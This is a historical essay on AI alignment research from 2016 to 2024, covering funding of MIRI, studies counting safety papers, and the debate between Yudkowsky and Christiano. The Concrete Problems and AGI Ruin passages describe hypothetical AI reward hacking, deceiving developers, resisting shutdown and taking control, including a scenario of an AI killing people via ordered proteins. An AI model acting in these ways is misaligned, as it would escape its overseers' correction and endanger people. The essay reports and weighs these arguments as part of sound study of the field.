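Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016. It had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers, but decided against the larger grant because it had reservations about MIRI's research. It gave the smaller sum partly in case its assessment was wrong. It also wanted to recognise MIRI's early work on alignment, attract more people to the field and support a new machine learning agenda MIRI had announced in May 2016. Part of the money compensated MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review.

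In 2017 Open Philanthropy renewed the grant at $3.75 million over three years. That was $1.25 million a year, about five-sixths of the annual figure it had rejected a year earlier. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by an unnamed machine learning researcher. The reviewer was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in machine learning generally and with at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with those qualifications who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's research. It had also made more grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement.

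The new review partly filled the biggest gap in the 2016 exercise, because it covered the result that no external expert had seen. But it was one opinion, and the advisers' views on balance still left Open Philanthropy sceptical. Open Philanthropy had, however, become more confident that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. That can be a good reason to fund unusual research, so the larger grant is not evidence that most experts had come to admire the work. A critic who had bet $1,000 that Open Philanthropy's next assessment would be no more favourable conceded the bet after the renewal.

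### Tone and the mainstream

In 2016 Open Philanthropy also wrote that MIRI often communicated in idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways, and that this had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of alignment. It said some were reluctant to work on the subject because they feared being associated with MIRI. It mentioned unprofessional behaviour by staff but gave no examples, so outsiders cannot check how common the problem was. The criticism still has some credibility because Open Philanthropy wanted the field to grow, knew many of the people involved, and let MIRI's staff read the criticism before publication.

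The technical papers, by contrast, put little emphasis on AI risk. The HOL paper hardly mentioned it, and one adviser complained that *Inductive Coherence* did not even suggest it was about safety. Readers who disliked MIRI's tone must have encountered that tone in its essays, online discussions and conversations.

There is little sign that MIRI's tone became more alarmed between 2012 and 2017. MIRI still thought catastrophe unusually likely compared with other safety researchers, and Open Philanthropy saw some value in that, because it wanted somebody to study how standard approaches could fail. But in its 2016 *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case*, MIRI suggested that smarter-than-human AI might be 15 years away or 150. In his reply to Dewey, Soares wrote that an advanced AI did not need a literal proof of safety to be worth running. If a safety-conscious team failed, he thought the most likely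 reasons were that its system did not work or that it was obviously misaligned and the team could not fix it. This was milder than Yudkowsky's 2012 statement that doom was guaranteed without proofs. The charge that warnings outgrew technical work therefore does not fit MIRI well in these years, since its research expanded without an increase in its public alarm.

Other people began to describe the problem in terms that mainstream researchers could accept. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter on research priorities for "robust and beneficial" AI. Its signatories included Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Stuart Russell and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The letter itself was mostly about AI's benefits. It called for research to avoid AI's pitfalls but did not mention extinction.

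The institute followed the letter with a grants competition that supported 37 projects. Musk paid for most of it, and Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000. After about a year and a half, the institute reported 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grant recipients had organised or attended, according to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). Dewey thought four projects were especially likely to help the field grow, and another nine seemed promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, though he had not studied them in depth. Eight grants went to people or organisations in the effective altruism community who would probably have done similar work anyway.

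Open Philanthropy also became more worried that some academics would describe their existing research as AI safety to get funding. The competition increased output, but the figures do not show how much was new alignment work. The letter may have had wider effects. An official at the US National Science Foundation contacted Russell partly because of it, and the foundation later included similar language in a call for proposals. Open Philanthropy also had the impression that journalists had begun to describe the concerns more accurately and sympathetically, though it could not tell how much the competition had contributed.

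*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* made the subject still more familiar to machine learning researchers in 2016. Its authors wrote about accidents, using the example of a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody had told it not to, or stop itself seeing any mess because its designers rewarded it for not finding any. They discussed five problems:

- avoiding harmful side effects
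- preventing reward hacking
- supervising a system when human feedback is expensive
- letting it explore without doing serious damage
- making it behave sensibly in unfamiliar situations

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) mostly proposed experiments rather than solutions. But a researcher could start on one of the problems with existing systems, without first accepting an argument about superintelligence, which made it easier to recruit people.

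MIRI took part in this more respectable discussion. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reports that Soares joined a panel at a conference in Asilomar, California, with researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI and universities. He debated Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI research group, there. MIRI's staff and several leading AI researchers also signed the Asilomar AI Principles, which warned about arms races and AI systems with the wrong values.

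Some prominent researchers still thought the discussion premature. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, said in 2015 that he did not worry about AI turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, argued in 2016 that experts did not see superintelligence as a threat, citing a poll of 80 AI researchers in which none expected it within ten years. The psychologist Steven Pinker was similarly dismissive in 2018.

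Ng's comparison depended on the danger being very distant. AI has advanced much faster than that, so the comparison is no longer a good reason to ignore the risk, though fast progress alone does not prove that catastrophe is likely. In a reply to Etzioni that year, Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe pointed out that the poll he relied on had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. A researcher could expect it in 30 years and still think people should start preparing.

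## The first counts of papers and costs, 2016 to 2022

Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI informed one grant but did not help other donors decide whether their money would achieve more elsewhere. By 2016 several organisations were working on AI risk, but nobody had compared what they produced. Over the next six years, four projects either made that comparison or tried to measure the field as a whole. They counted different things, so output could fall by one count and rise by another.

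### What the money bought

An analyst who writes under the name Larks reviewed the field's research every year from 2016 to 2021. Larks had a background in investment and assessed research organisations much as an analyst assesses companies, by reading their papers, asking for their budgets and judging how much useful research each had produced for the money. Larks also divided each organisation's reserves by its planned spending for the next year to see how urgently it needed donations.

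The 2020 review covered MIRI; the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley; and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small think tank. The table divides each organization's spending by the number of its works that Larks described individually. Larks did not make this calculation, and the results show that it is a poor way to compare the organizations.

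| Organisation | Spending in 2020 | Works described | Spending per work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCRI | $300,000 | 4 | $75,000 |
| CHAI | $1,650,000 | 10 | $165,000 |
| MIRI | $7,500,000 | 3 | $2,500,000 |

Taken literally, these figures make GCRI 33 times as productive as MIRI. But none of GCRI's four works was technical alignment research. One was about defending the Earth from asteroids, one about estimating the probability of existential catastrophes, and Larks labelled the other two near-term AI. CHAI's ten works included a new edition of Russell's AI textbook, which has only one chapter on ethics and safety, and a "super-detailed" survey of the whole field. CHAI had also produced far more than Larks had time to describe, so its true cost per paper was lower.

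MIRI's three works were all forum posts that Larks had found insightful. One was a series of posts in which Scott Garrabrant, the lead author of *Logical Induction*, set out a new mathematical way of describing agents. MIRI had stopped publishing most of its research, so outsiders could not count all of it. In 2016, MIRI spent about $1.75 million and Larks discussed eight of its papers, or one for roughly every $220,000. By 2020, it was spending four times as much and publishing less.

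Larks saw no good way for a donor to handle secret research. Donors who fund it on trust may pay charlatans or people who are doing very little, but refusing to fund it gives researchers a reason to publish ideas that might be dangerous. In 2020 Larks praised the little that MIRI had released but would not endorse funding a large organisation that had shown no tangible results for years, and planned a significant donation to CHAI instead. Larks wrote these conclusions in a simple cipher so that readers would make up their own minds first. Within days MIRI announced that its main research programme since 2017 had made too little progress and that it would change direction, which supported Larks's caution about unseen work in this case.

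Larks relied on subjective judgement even for published work, because nobody could measure how much a paper had reduced the risk from AI. A charity evaluator, by contrast, can estimate what it costs to save a life, and an investor can look at profits. Larks asked what each paper added and whether someone with no interest in AI risk would have written it anyway. The second question could change the ranking. In 2016 Larks was more confident that research from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Bostrom's group at Oxford, would prove useful, but believed that nobody else would do MIRI's research if MIRI stopped. Larks therefore planned to give to both, with somewhat more to MIRI.

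Such judgements depend on the reviewer's expertise and impartiality. Larks valued technical papers most but found them the hardest to assess, and did not generally check their proofs. Larks also admitted to not really following the mathematics of *Inductive Coherence*, one of the papers that had not impressed Open Philanthropy's reviewers. By 2021 Larks had so many conflicts of interest, some confidential, that readers had to assume one for every organisation in the review.

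The comparison also covered less of the field each year, because more and more of the best work came from OpenAI and DeepMind, and Larks had no budget figures for their safety teams. Donors could do little for these teams anyway, but an estimate of the cost of alignment research would have had to include their spending.

### Selecting papers by motive or by keyword

Larks read whatever seemed relevant. In 2020, Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* gave donors a more systematic list of research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. Their main criterion was motive, so they left out any paper that its authors would probably have written without worrying about transformative AI, however useful it might be for safety. A paper did not have to mention this worry, because some researchers avoid doing so for the sake of appearances.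 Riedel and Deibel therefore often had to guess why somebody had written a paper.

They divided the research into technical safety, such as alignment and agent foundations, and "meta" safety, such as forecasting and governance. To find this research, they asked 17 organisations interested in AI safety for their publications and searched existing reviews. They aimed to include nearly all of those organisations' formal publications from 2016 to 2020, and found about 360. The database also held about 570 other works, including older papers, blog posts and research from elsewhere, but its coverage of these was patchy.

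Researchers outside the 17 organisations were therefore easy to miss. The database listed AugMix, a 2019 paper by Dan Hendrycks and co-authors, some of them at DeepMind. It left out another 2019 paper with Hendrycks as first author, on how well image classifiers cope with corrupted pictures, which had about four times as many citations but no co-author at DeepMind. Riedel added the second paper after a researcher complained, but he expected to remove it later because he thought it would have existed even if nobody had been concerned about transformative AI. He said he would apply the same test to similar papers from DeepMind, but a paper from an organisation known for its interest in safety was more likely to enter the database in the first place.

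Riedel and Deibel divided the credit for a paper equally among the organisations that had supported it, though they knew that the real contributions were rarely equal. Larks used their totals in the 2020 review and noted that FHI had by far the most citations for meta safety, while CHAI came second for technical safety. Riedel and Deibel warned readers not to treat citation counts as a measure of importance, since they mostly show how much people have discussed a paper.

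Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched by keyword instead and found a very different field. They searched the academic databases Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for publications from 1985 to 2019. They adjusted their search terms until about 90% of a sample of the results was relevant, but this does not show how many relevant papers the searches missed. Their search for value alignment, for example, required the word "ethics", which a mathematical paper on the subject might never use. They also put "friendly AI" and "existential risk" under AI ethics, so some of alignment's founding literature did not count as technical research.

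Juric and colleagues found that research had grown strongly since 2015. The largest contribution came from interpretability and explainable AI, which try to show how a system reaches its answers. *Expert Systems with Applications* published the most papers of any technical journal, 249, and common keywords included decision trees and fuzzy systems, which had little to do with the warnings about superintelligence. There was much less research on reward hacking and on interruptibility, which concerns whether people can safely stop a system. Juric and colleagues attributed most of the growth to near-term uses in areas such as medicine and transport. Their figures are weak evidence against the charge that technical work lagged behind the warnings of catastrophe, because most of the new papers were not about that danger.

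Juric and colleagues also concluded that most of the field's technical problems were still open. Researchers had not agreed on what counts as an explanation of an AI's decision. No general defence worked against all adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a system fail. The most interesting ideas for value alignment depended on assumptions that nobody had yet validated. This was a reasonable summary, but it was based on surveys and their own judgement rather than on the paper counts, and they acknowledged that they had not read all the papers they counted. They did not say how close these problems had been to a solution in 2015, so readers cannot tell from the study how much the growth in output helped.

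### Sorting the field by topic

In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) collected far more kinds of writing, including blogs, books, newsletters and interview transcripts. Their main analysis used 707 papers from the preprint server arXiv and 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum. They found that annual output had risen from fewer than 20 articles in 2017 to more than 400 by 2022. Some of that increase may only reflect a change of venue, since the forum opened only in 2018 and people had previously discussed alignment on other sites.

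They wanted to see whether the field's main topics would emerge from the texts without anyone choosing them beforehand. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They took the title and abstract of each paper. Posts do not always have abstracts, so for these they used the first two to five paragraphs.
2. They ran the text through SPECTER, a language model that converts it into 768 numbers. The numbers work like coordinates on a map, and articles on similar subjects end up close together.
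3. They sorted the articles into five groups with a method called k-means. It begins with five provisional centres and assigns each article to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its articles, and repeats the process until the groups stop changing.
4. They looked at the most prolific authors and most common words in each group, and gave it a name.

To illustrate the third step, suppose four articles have positions 1, 2, 9 and 10 on a line, and the method starts with centres at 1 and 2. It assigns the first article to the first centre and the other three to the second, which moves to their average position, 7. The article at 2 is now closer to the first centre, so the method moves it to the first group. The centres then move to 1.5 and 9.5 and stay there, so the method finds the two obvious groups despite a poor start.

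It cannot decide how many groups there should be, because adding more always makes the fit look better. Kirchner and colleagues compared the fit for different numbers of groups before choosing five, and conceded that the choice was partly subjective. They described the groups as follows:

| Group | Subject | Articles | Usual place of publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | Basic theory, including agent foundations | 988 | Alignment Forum |
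| Value alignment | Working out what people want and keeping AI from acting against it | 670 | Alignment Forum |
| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | 593 | arXiv |
| Agent alignment | Systems that act in an environment, usually trained by trial and error | 567 | arXiv |
| AI governance | Politics, economics and ethics | 383 | Alignment Forum |

The groups add up to 3,201 articles, but the main analysis includes only 2,845 papers and posts, so the group sizes are best read as approximate. Theorists mostly wrote on the forum, while people who worked with actual AI systems mostly wrote papers.

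A few people also wrote much of the theory. The five most prolific authors in alignment foundations, the largest topic in the field by number of articles, had 444 articles between them. That equals 45% of the articles on that topic, though the true share is lower if they wrote some of these together. In tool alignment, the top five's figure was 13%.

### The apparent fall in 2020

Riedel and Deibel counted almost a third fewer formal papers from the safety organisations in 2020 than in 2019, although they had expected technical research to keep growing.

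| Technical safety research counted | 2019 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal papers from the safety organisations | 73 | 50 | −32% |
| Formal papers from all sources | 92 | 82 | −11% |
| With blog and forum posts included | 125 | 161 | +29% |

They could not explain the fall. Most of the missing papers were conference papers, which the pandemic might have reduced, but the number of conference papers on meta safety had gone up. Researchers might not yet have told their organisations about recent work, but that should have affected meta safety too, which showed no such fall. Their method of dating papers should have raised the count for 2020. They dated a preprint by its first appearance but changed the date when a journal or conference published it, so the 2020 count included both new preprints and older ones that had just been published. MIRI's only formal papers for 2020, for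 example, were preprints from several years earlier.

Part of the answer may be that research was moving outside the safety organisations. Papers from elsewhere rose from 19 to 32 (the second row of the table minus the first), but coverage of these papers was patchy, so this is only weak evidence. Riedel and Deibel considered their data too weak to support any of the explanations and decided not to analyse how each organisation's output had changed over time.

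Kirchner and colleagues ran into a similar problem. They had started from Riedel and Deibel's collection and added papers from other bibliographies, and the number of arXiv papers appeared to drop sharply after 2019. Forum posts were still increasing quickly, so they suspected they had missed recent papers. They trained a classifier to distinguish the alignment papers in their collection from other papers that those papers cited, used it to score everything in arXiv's AI section, and kept whatever scored above 75%. This added 4,621 papers, more than six times their original number. With these included, the number of arXiv papers rose about as steeply as the number of forum posts.

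Kirchner and colleagues were probably right that the fall in the original list was an artefact, because a list compiled by hand is usually least complete for the most recent years. But the size of their correction is hard to trust. Given a random alignment paper and a random paper from the other group, their classifier scored the alignment paper higher about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They checked some results by eye but gave no error rate for the added papers, so nobody can correct the total for false positives. The 4,621 papers are better evidence that the original list was incomplete than of how much alignment research existed.

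The same explanation may account for some of the fall that Riedel and Deibel saw, since they published their figures before 2020 ended. It does not explain why only technical papers were missing.

### Whether a forum post counts as research

The four projects would have treated the same piece of writing very differently. The table applies their rules to three imaginary examples.

| Work | Larks | Riedel and Deibel | Juric and colleagues | Kirchner and colleagues |
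|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal article on explaining an AI's medical diagnoses | No | No | Yes | Unlikely |
| MIRI preprint on logical uncertainty | Yes | Yes | Only if it matches a search term | Yes |
| Little-known Alignment Forum post on logical uncertainty | Unlikely | No | No | Yes |

The strongest reason to count posts is that much of the research appeared nowhere else. Alignment researchers used the forum because it was fast, and a count without forum posts leaves out most of their theoretical work, including nearly everything new that the public could read from MIRI in 2020. Juric and colleagues knew such work existed but could not find it in academic databases. They thought ideas in blogs and comment threads were harder to share, so other researchers were more likely to waste time reinventing them.

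On the other hand, a post is usually smaller than a paper. It may contain a new theorem, a summary of somebody else's argument or a half-formed idea that its author later abandons, and nobody has to review it first. Researchers also use the forum to announce papers, so the same result can appear in both places. Riedel and Deibel included only posts that had become well known, and called even that selection haphazard.

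Their figures show how much depends on the value of a post. If the 125 and 161 works in their widest count consist of the 92 and 82 formal papers plus posts, there were 33 posts in 2019 and 79 in 2020. Let *w* be the value of a post as a fraction of a paper. Total output was then 92 + 33*w* in 2019 and 82 + 79*w* in 2020, and the two are equal when

*w* = (92 − 82) ÷ (79 − 33) ≈ 0.22.

Technical output fell in 2020 unless an average post was worth at least about a fifth of a paper. The well-known posts in this database seem to meet that standard easily, but it would be much harder for posts on the forum as a whole to meet. Kirchner and colleagues gave every forum post the same weight as a paper, which meant that Stuart Armstrong of FHI had at least 239 articles. By comparison, all 17 of Riedel and Deibel's safety organisations together had published about 360 formal works in five years.

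## MIRI turns from research to warning, 2020 to 2024

These counts could not measure the private research programme that MIRI largely gave up on in December 2020. Over the next three years, MIRI's leaders said more and more openly that humanity would probably not survive advanced AI, and in January 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research. This episode fits the charge that warnings outgrew technical work better than any other in the field's history.

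### A private research programme fails

MIRI began the programme in 2017 to find a new way to build AI that people could understand and align from the start. Its researchers hoped to avoid relying on gradient descent, the method of gradually adjusting a neural network that underlies modern machine learning. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort.

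Soares did not know why. MIRI might have carried out the work badly, the problem might be very hard, or the underlying theory might be wrong. Some colleagues still hoped to rescue the project, while others left. Agent foundations, the older programme that Open Philanthropy had reviewed, continued with a team of the same size.

MIRI's leaders had lost hope in their project partly because it was moving too slowly, given how soon they thought AGI might arrive, which is a sensible reason to drop it. MIRI said they were still just as pessimistic about most other proposals for aligning AI, but the failure of their own project was weak evidence for that pessimism.

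Suppose someone thinks alignment is equally likely to be merely hard or almost impossible in the time available, and expects a project as ambitious as MIRI's to fail 90% of the time in the first case and 99% in the second. The project's failure multiplies the odds that alignment is almost impossible by 0.99 ÷ 0.90 = 1.1, which raises the probability from 50% to about 52%. Outsiders could not learn much more than this from the failure, because they had not seen enough of the work to tell which of Soares's explanations was right.

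### Despair in public

In November 2021 MIRI began publishing long conversations between its leaders and other researchers, including Christiano. Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim" and saw no way out "through hard work alone", remarks that MIRI quoted in its 2024 strategy. He hoped for a "miracle", meaning a pleasant surprise that proved part of his thinking wrong.

He was equally gloomy about other people's research. He thought most researchers avoided the central problems because they preferred projects sure to end in a publishable paper. He believed Christiano's basic ideas were all wrong, but that ten more people like Christiano might make progress. He respected Chris Olah's work on interpretability but expected it to achieve too little, too late.

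On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post announcing a new MIRI strategy, "Death with Dignity". A reply, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, breaks his argument into three claims: that humanity is very likely doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a plausible plan; that people should therefore try to maximise the log odds of survival; and that the best way to do so is to think of the task as dying with dignity.

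If *p* is the probability of survival, the log odds are

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)).

Raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds, and so does raising it from 50% to 67%. The two improvements score about the same on this scale, so people who think survival very unlikely can still see their work as worthwhile. But the second improvement would save about 17 times as many lives on average, so the scale is more useful for keeping up morale than for choosing between the two. The reply objected only to the third claim, because its author found the thought of dying with dignity depressing and expected it to make people work less well.

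The post's date, April Fools' Day, caused confusion. TIME (2023) reported that Yudkowsky had put the chance of human survival at 0%, and said this was no joke. As evidence, it cited MIRI's policy of not matching its employees' retirement savings. But MIRI's spokesperson had explained the policy by saying that AI would disrupt the future "for worse or for better", which suggests that MIRI expected enormous change rather than certain extinction.

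Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed an explanation that the post's title was a joke and its 0% was not literal, but that the despair was real. Not all of MIRI's researchers shared that despair. In a survey about a year earlier, five of them put the chance of AI turning out disastrously at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%, though these five may not have been typical of the staff.

Yudkowsky's tone had become more pessimistic. In 2012 he still thought a carefully designed AI might work, but by 2022 he no longer expected anyone to build one in time.

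Soares had changed less, and his pessimism in 2022 was not simply a reaction to MIRI's failed research. The Financial Times reported in 2014 that he saw only a 5% chance of building sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. He became more hopeful after a conference in Puerto Rico, where important people in AI seemed cooperative and well informed, but he later lost that hope.

Some of the change across the field may also have come from people admitting what they already believed. In a comment on Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that the tone of discussion had shifted quickly once he "was first to say everybody's dead". He suspected that others had kept quiet because they worried how people would react.

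### The case for near-certain doom

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), published that June, gave the reasons for this despair in 43 numbered points. The main argument has six premises:

1. AI will become far more capable than people, and such a system could kill everyone even if it started with little more than an internet connection. It might, for example, order proteins by email and pay someone to mix them into the beginnings of a tiny, self-copying weapon.
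2. People cannot simply decide not to build it. Powerful chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, so within two years of one developer becoming able to destroy the world, five more could do so.
3. A weak, safe AI would not solve this, because somebody else would build a strong one. The first developers would need an aligned system powerful enough to stop all the others, a step that Yudkowsky called a "pivotal act".
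4. They would have to get that system right on the first critical try, because nobody would survive to learn from a failure.
5. Current methods will not achieve this. Developers can safely train a system only while it is weak, and its good behaviour may break down once it is strong. They also cannot read its goals from its internal workings or check plans that they do not understand.
6. Researchers are not on course to find better methods in time.

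To support the fifth premise, Yudkowsky relied heavily on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection shaped people entirely by how many descendants they left, yet people did not end up wanting as many descendants as possible, and they invented contraception once they were clever enough. He expected gradient descent to produce AI systems whose goals similarly differed from the objective they were trained on. He also mentioned that MIRI had tried and failed to describe mathematically an agent that would let people shut it down but would not try to make them do so.

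Yudkowsky thought alignment was possible in principle. He wrote that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. He would have settled for a powerful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

His sixth premise was that most safety researchers worked on whatever they could appear to solve, and that the field could not recognise real progress if it happened. This premise took his argument from a hard problem to near-certain doom. He said another billion dollars would "produce mostly noise". Part of his evidence was that nobody else had written such a list. That is weak evidence about how good the researchers were, because someone could understand the difficulties well and prefer to work on them rather than list them.

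A conclusion this strong requires great confidence in every premise. If each of the six had an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all of them were true would be

0.9⁶ ≈ 53%.

For the overall probability to reach 95%, each premise would need a probability of about 99%. Modest doubts about each premise can therefore remove the near-certainty of catastrophe while still leaving a serious risk. This calculation is not an estimate of the danger, because the premises are not really independent and AI might cause a catastrophe even if one of them were false.

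### Christiano's reply

Christiano, who had led OpenAI's alignment team, answered two weeks later with 19 points of agreement and 27 of disagreement. He accepted that AI had a good chance of permanently taking control from people, and that dangerous systems might arrive soon. He also agreed that many alignment projects made no progress on the main difficulties, and that no existing plan was likely to work without a lot of revision. But he rejected Yudkowsky's confidence that research would fail.

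Much of their disagreement was about how much researchers could learn before the first critical try. Christiano agreed that people would have to get that try right, but he expected them to learn a great deal from earlier experiments. Yudkowsky had argued that an AI might learn to deceive its developers and so hide its other faults. Christiano pointed out that researchers could study deception in weaker systems. He argued that solving it would let them look for the other faults, which would hardly matter if deception remained unsolved.

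Christiano also thought Yudkowsky had inferred too much from MIRI's failures. Society had put very little effort into alignment, and he doubted that MIRI could have made significant progress on most of the problems that established fields routinely solve. Its failure to describe an agent that would accept being shut down was therefore not much evidence that nobody could build one. He accused Yudkowsky of assuming too readily that if a technique did not work immediately, further research on it would not help. Ruling out a technique would require considering all the ways future researchers might improve it.

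The two also disagreed about how AI would develop. Christiano thought it would improve gradually and contribute usefully to alignment research before it could overpower everyone. He expected developers to keep training their systems as the systems grew more capable, so good behaviour would not have to survive one enormous jump in ability. He thought animal breeding was a better comparison for AI training than natural selection, because breeders choose the traits they want. Humans carefully bred for friendliness, he thought, would probably have been friendly, at least up to ordinary human levels of ability.

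AI systems now do a substantial amount of AI research and have not taken control, which fits Christiano's picture better than one in which a single machine suddenly leaps ahead. But they speed up capabilities research as well as alignment research.

Christiano's forecasts have not all been good either. In the 2021 conversations he gave AI less than an 8% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. In the comments on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, one reader thought Christiano's record was still better than Yudkowsky's, but only somewhat. Others argued that Yudkowsky's most important predictions concern systems more powerful than any that exist today. If so, present evidence can neither refute nor confirm them. Christiano had complained in 2022 that this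 made Yudkowsky's record impossible to assess.

Christiano called several of Yudkowsky's claims "wildly overconfident", but his own post was much less dramatic. *Linkpost Christiano on agreement disagreement with Yudkowsky* recommended it to readers but said it lacked the "rhetorical oomph" of Yudkowsky's post. A long list of qualified disagreements attracts less attention than a prediction that everyone will die, which put people who agreed with Christiano at a disadvantage in public.

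### Whether to trust Yudkowsky's forecasts

Most people could not assess these arguments for themselves, so many relied on Yudkowsky's judgement. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, warned against this in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (2022), published on the same day as Christiano's reply. He argued that Yudkowsky had a mixed forecasting record at best and tended to hold dramatic views too confidently. Garfinkel thought people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who seemed clever and had thought about AI risk for a reasonable time.

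Garfinkel's examples included Yudkowsky's early predictions that nanotechnology would soon threaten human extinction and that his small team could build AGI by about 2010. These were serious mistakes, but Yudkowsky was about 20 when he made them. According to MIRI's own history, he and his co-founders set up the institute in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. He later decided that assumption was completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003.

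In a later forecast, Yudkowsky was confident that AI would advance in a sudden jump, in one place and without much computing power. Instead, large companies have improved it over many years with enormous amounts of computing power. This mistake is more damaging because *AGI Ruin* also depends on a view of how AI will develop, including the expectation that rapid gains are likely to break earlier safety measures.

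Several people defended Yudkowsky in the comments. One argued that readers mostly need help deciding which ideas to take seriously, not exact probabilities. Even if Yudkowsky's probabilities for his biggest claims were twice as high as they should be, he might be unusually good at spotting what mattered, which could help a funder choose between projects. Readers could also correct for his overconfidence and then give considerable weight to the more moderate view that remained.

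Garfinkel's supporters answered, fairly, that an original thinker need not be good at estimating risk. Yudkowsky recognised the importance of alignment long before most AI researchers did, which is a good reason to study his arguments but not to adopt his probability of doom. Garfinkel later wrote that he should either have dropped his overall claim about how much to defer to Yudkowsky or defended it more explicitly. Garfinkel's examples were also a selection of failures, and a fair measure of Yudkowsky's accuracy would need to include the forecasts he got right.

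### How much progress a young field should make

In 2022 some people in the field suggested that progress had been slow simply because hardly anyone had tried to solve alignment. They estimated that about 150 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, up from perhaps five a decade earlier. They also thought a solution might be closer than it felt, because researchers are bad at predicting breakthroughs. Wilbur Wright, for example, reportedly thought powered flight was fifty years away two years before he and his brother achieved it.

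This is a good reply to anyone who treats slow progress as proof that the problem can't be solved. But the same optimists thought alignment probably needed tens of thousands of researchers for several decades. Even 10,000 people working for 20 years would do 200,000 years of research, which would take a field of 150 more than 1,300 years. If AGI was only ten years away, their explanation was another reason to worry.

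Critics also doubted that adding people would lead to more progress. One critic thought that a group of 20 often does better than thousands on a difficult problem, and said leading alignment researchers complained of spending too much time on newcomers. The same critic thought the number of research groups had grown quickly, but almost none had a new agenda.

In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, complained that the alignment field was much too small and that few of its members were working directly on the main problem, which was how to supervise systems that people could no longer understand. He accepted that superhuman AI could be very dangerous but was optimistic that people could align it.

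| Alignment researchers | Compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 300 in the whole field | 100,000 machine learning researchers | 1 to 333 |
| 300 in the whole field | 30,000 people at one machine learning conference | 1 to 100 |
| 7 on OpenAI's scalable alignment team | 400 OpenAI employees | 1 to 57 |

Aschenbrenner emphasised the first comparison, which he rounded to 1 to 300. That ratio probably exaggerates the imbalance, because many machine learning researchers do not work on making general AI more powerful. The OpenAI figures give a better picture of what a leading company was doing, though not all of its 400 employees were researchers. By any of these measures, alignment was a very small part of AI research.

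Aschenbrenner was just as critical of the field's methods. He thought that MIRI's theory and Christiano's recent mathematical work had too little connection with real AI systems, and that interpretability was useful but unlikely to produce results in time. Companies trained their chatbots on human ratings, a method he expected to stop working when people could no longer judge the answers. Their best plan was to use each generation of AI to help align the next. He thought this might work but was far too improvised to be the main plan.

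Unlike Yudkowsky, he concluded that people should try much harder. He wrote that the effort so far would not have been enough to build GPT-4, so the failure to solve alignment was almost no evidence that the problem was insoluble. He wanted projects on the scale of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up COVID-19 vaccine development. One reader objected that people have conflicting values, so no AI could be aligned with all of them, and that hope of a technical solution might encourage companies to keep racing. Another replied that an AI aligned with almost any ordinary person would still be much better than one that killed everybody.

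OpenAI soon tried something close to what Aschenbrenner wanted. In July 2023 it created a "Superalignment" team, promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured so far, and aimed to solve the problem in four years. Aschenbrenner joined the team, but OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024 after both team leaders left.

The wider field kept growing. Stephen McAleese, who has tracked its size, estimated that the equivalent of about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2022 and about 600 in 2025. AI companies were also hiring quickly, so this growth does not show that alignment was catching up. Even the 2025 figure was far below the tens of thousands that the optimists had thought necessary.

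### Policy comes first

MIRI instead concluded from the slow progress that alignment researchers were very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent extinction. In an autumn 2023 poll, its researchers' median forecast was that AGI would arrive in nine years. In January 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced three objectives: an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, public communication to support that goal, and research. He said policy and communication would probably take priority over research.

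Bourgon gave two main reasons for the change. MIRI had become less hopeful about technical solutions, and politicians and the public had responded better than it expected to its warnings, including Yudkowsky's 2023 article in TIME. MIRI still thought policy was very unlikely to work, but considered every other plan it knew of even less promising.

In *April 2024 Newsletter*, Stewart (2024) reported that MIRI was expanding its communications team and starting a group to study the technical side of regulation. MIRI hoped the group would have five to eight members by the end of the year. In May, MIRI said its communications goal was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Yudkowsky and Soares made their case to a wider audience in a 2025 book.

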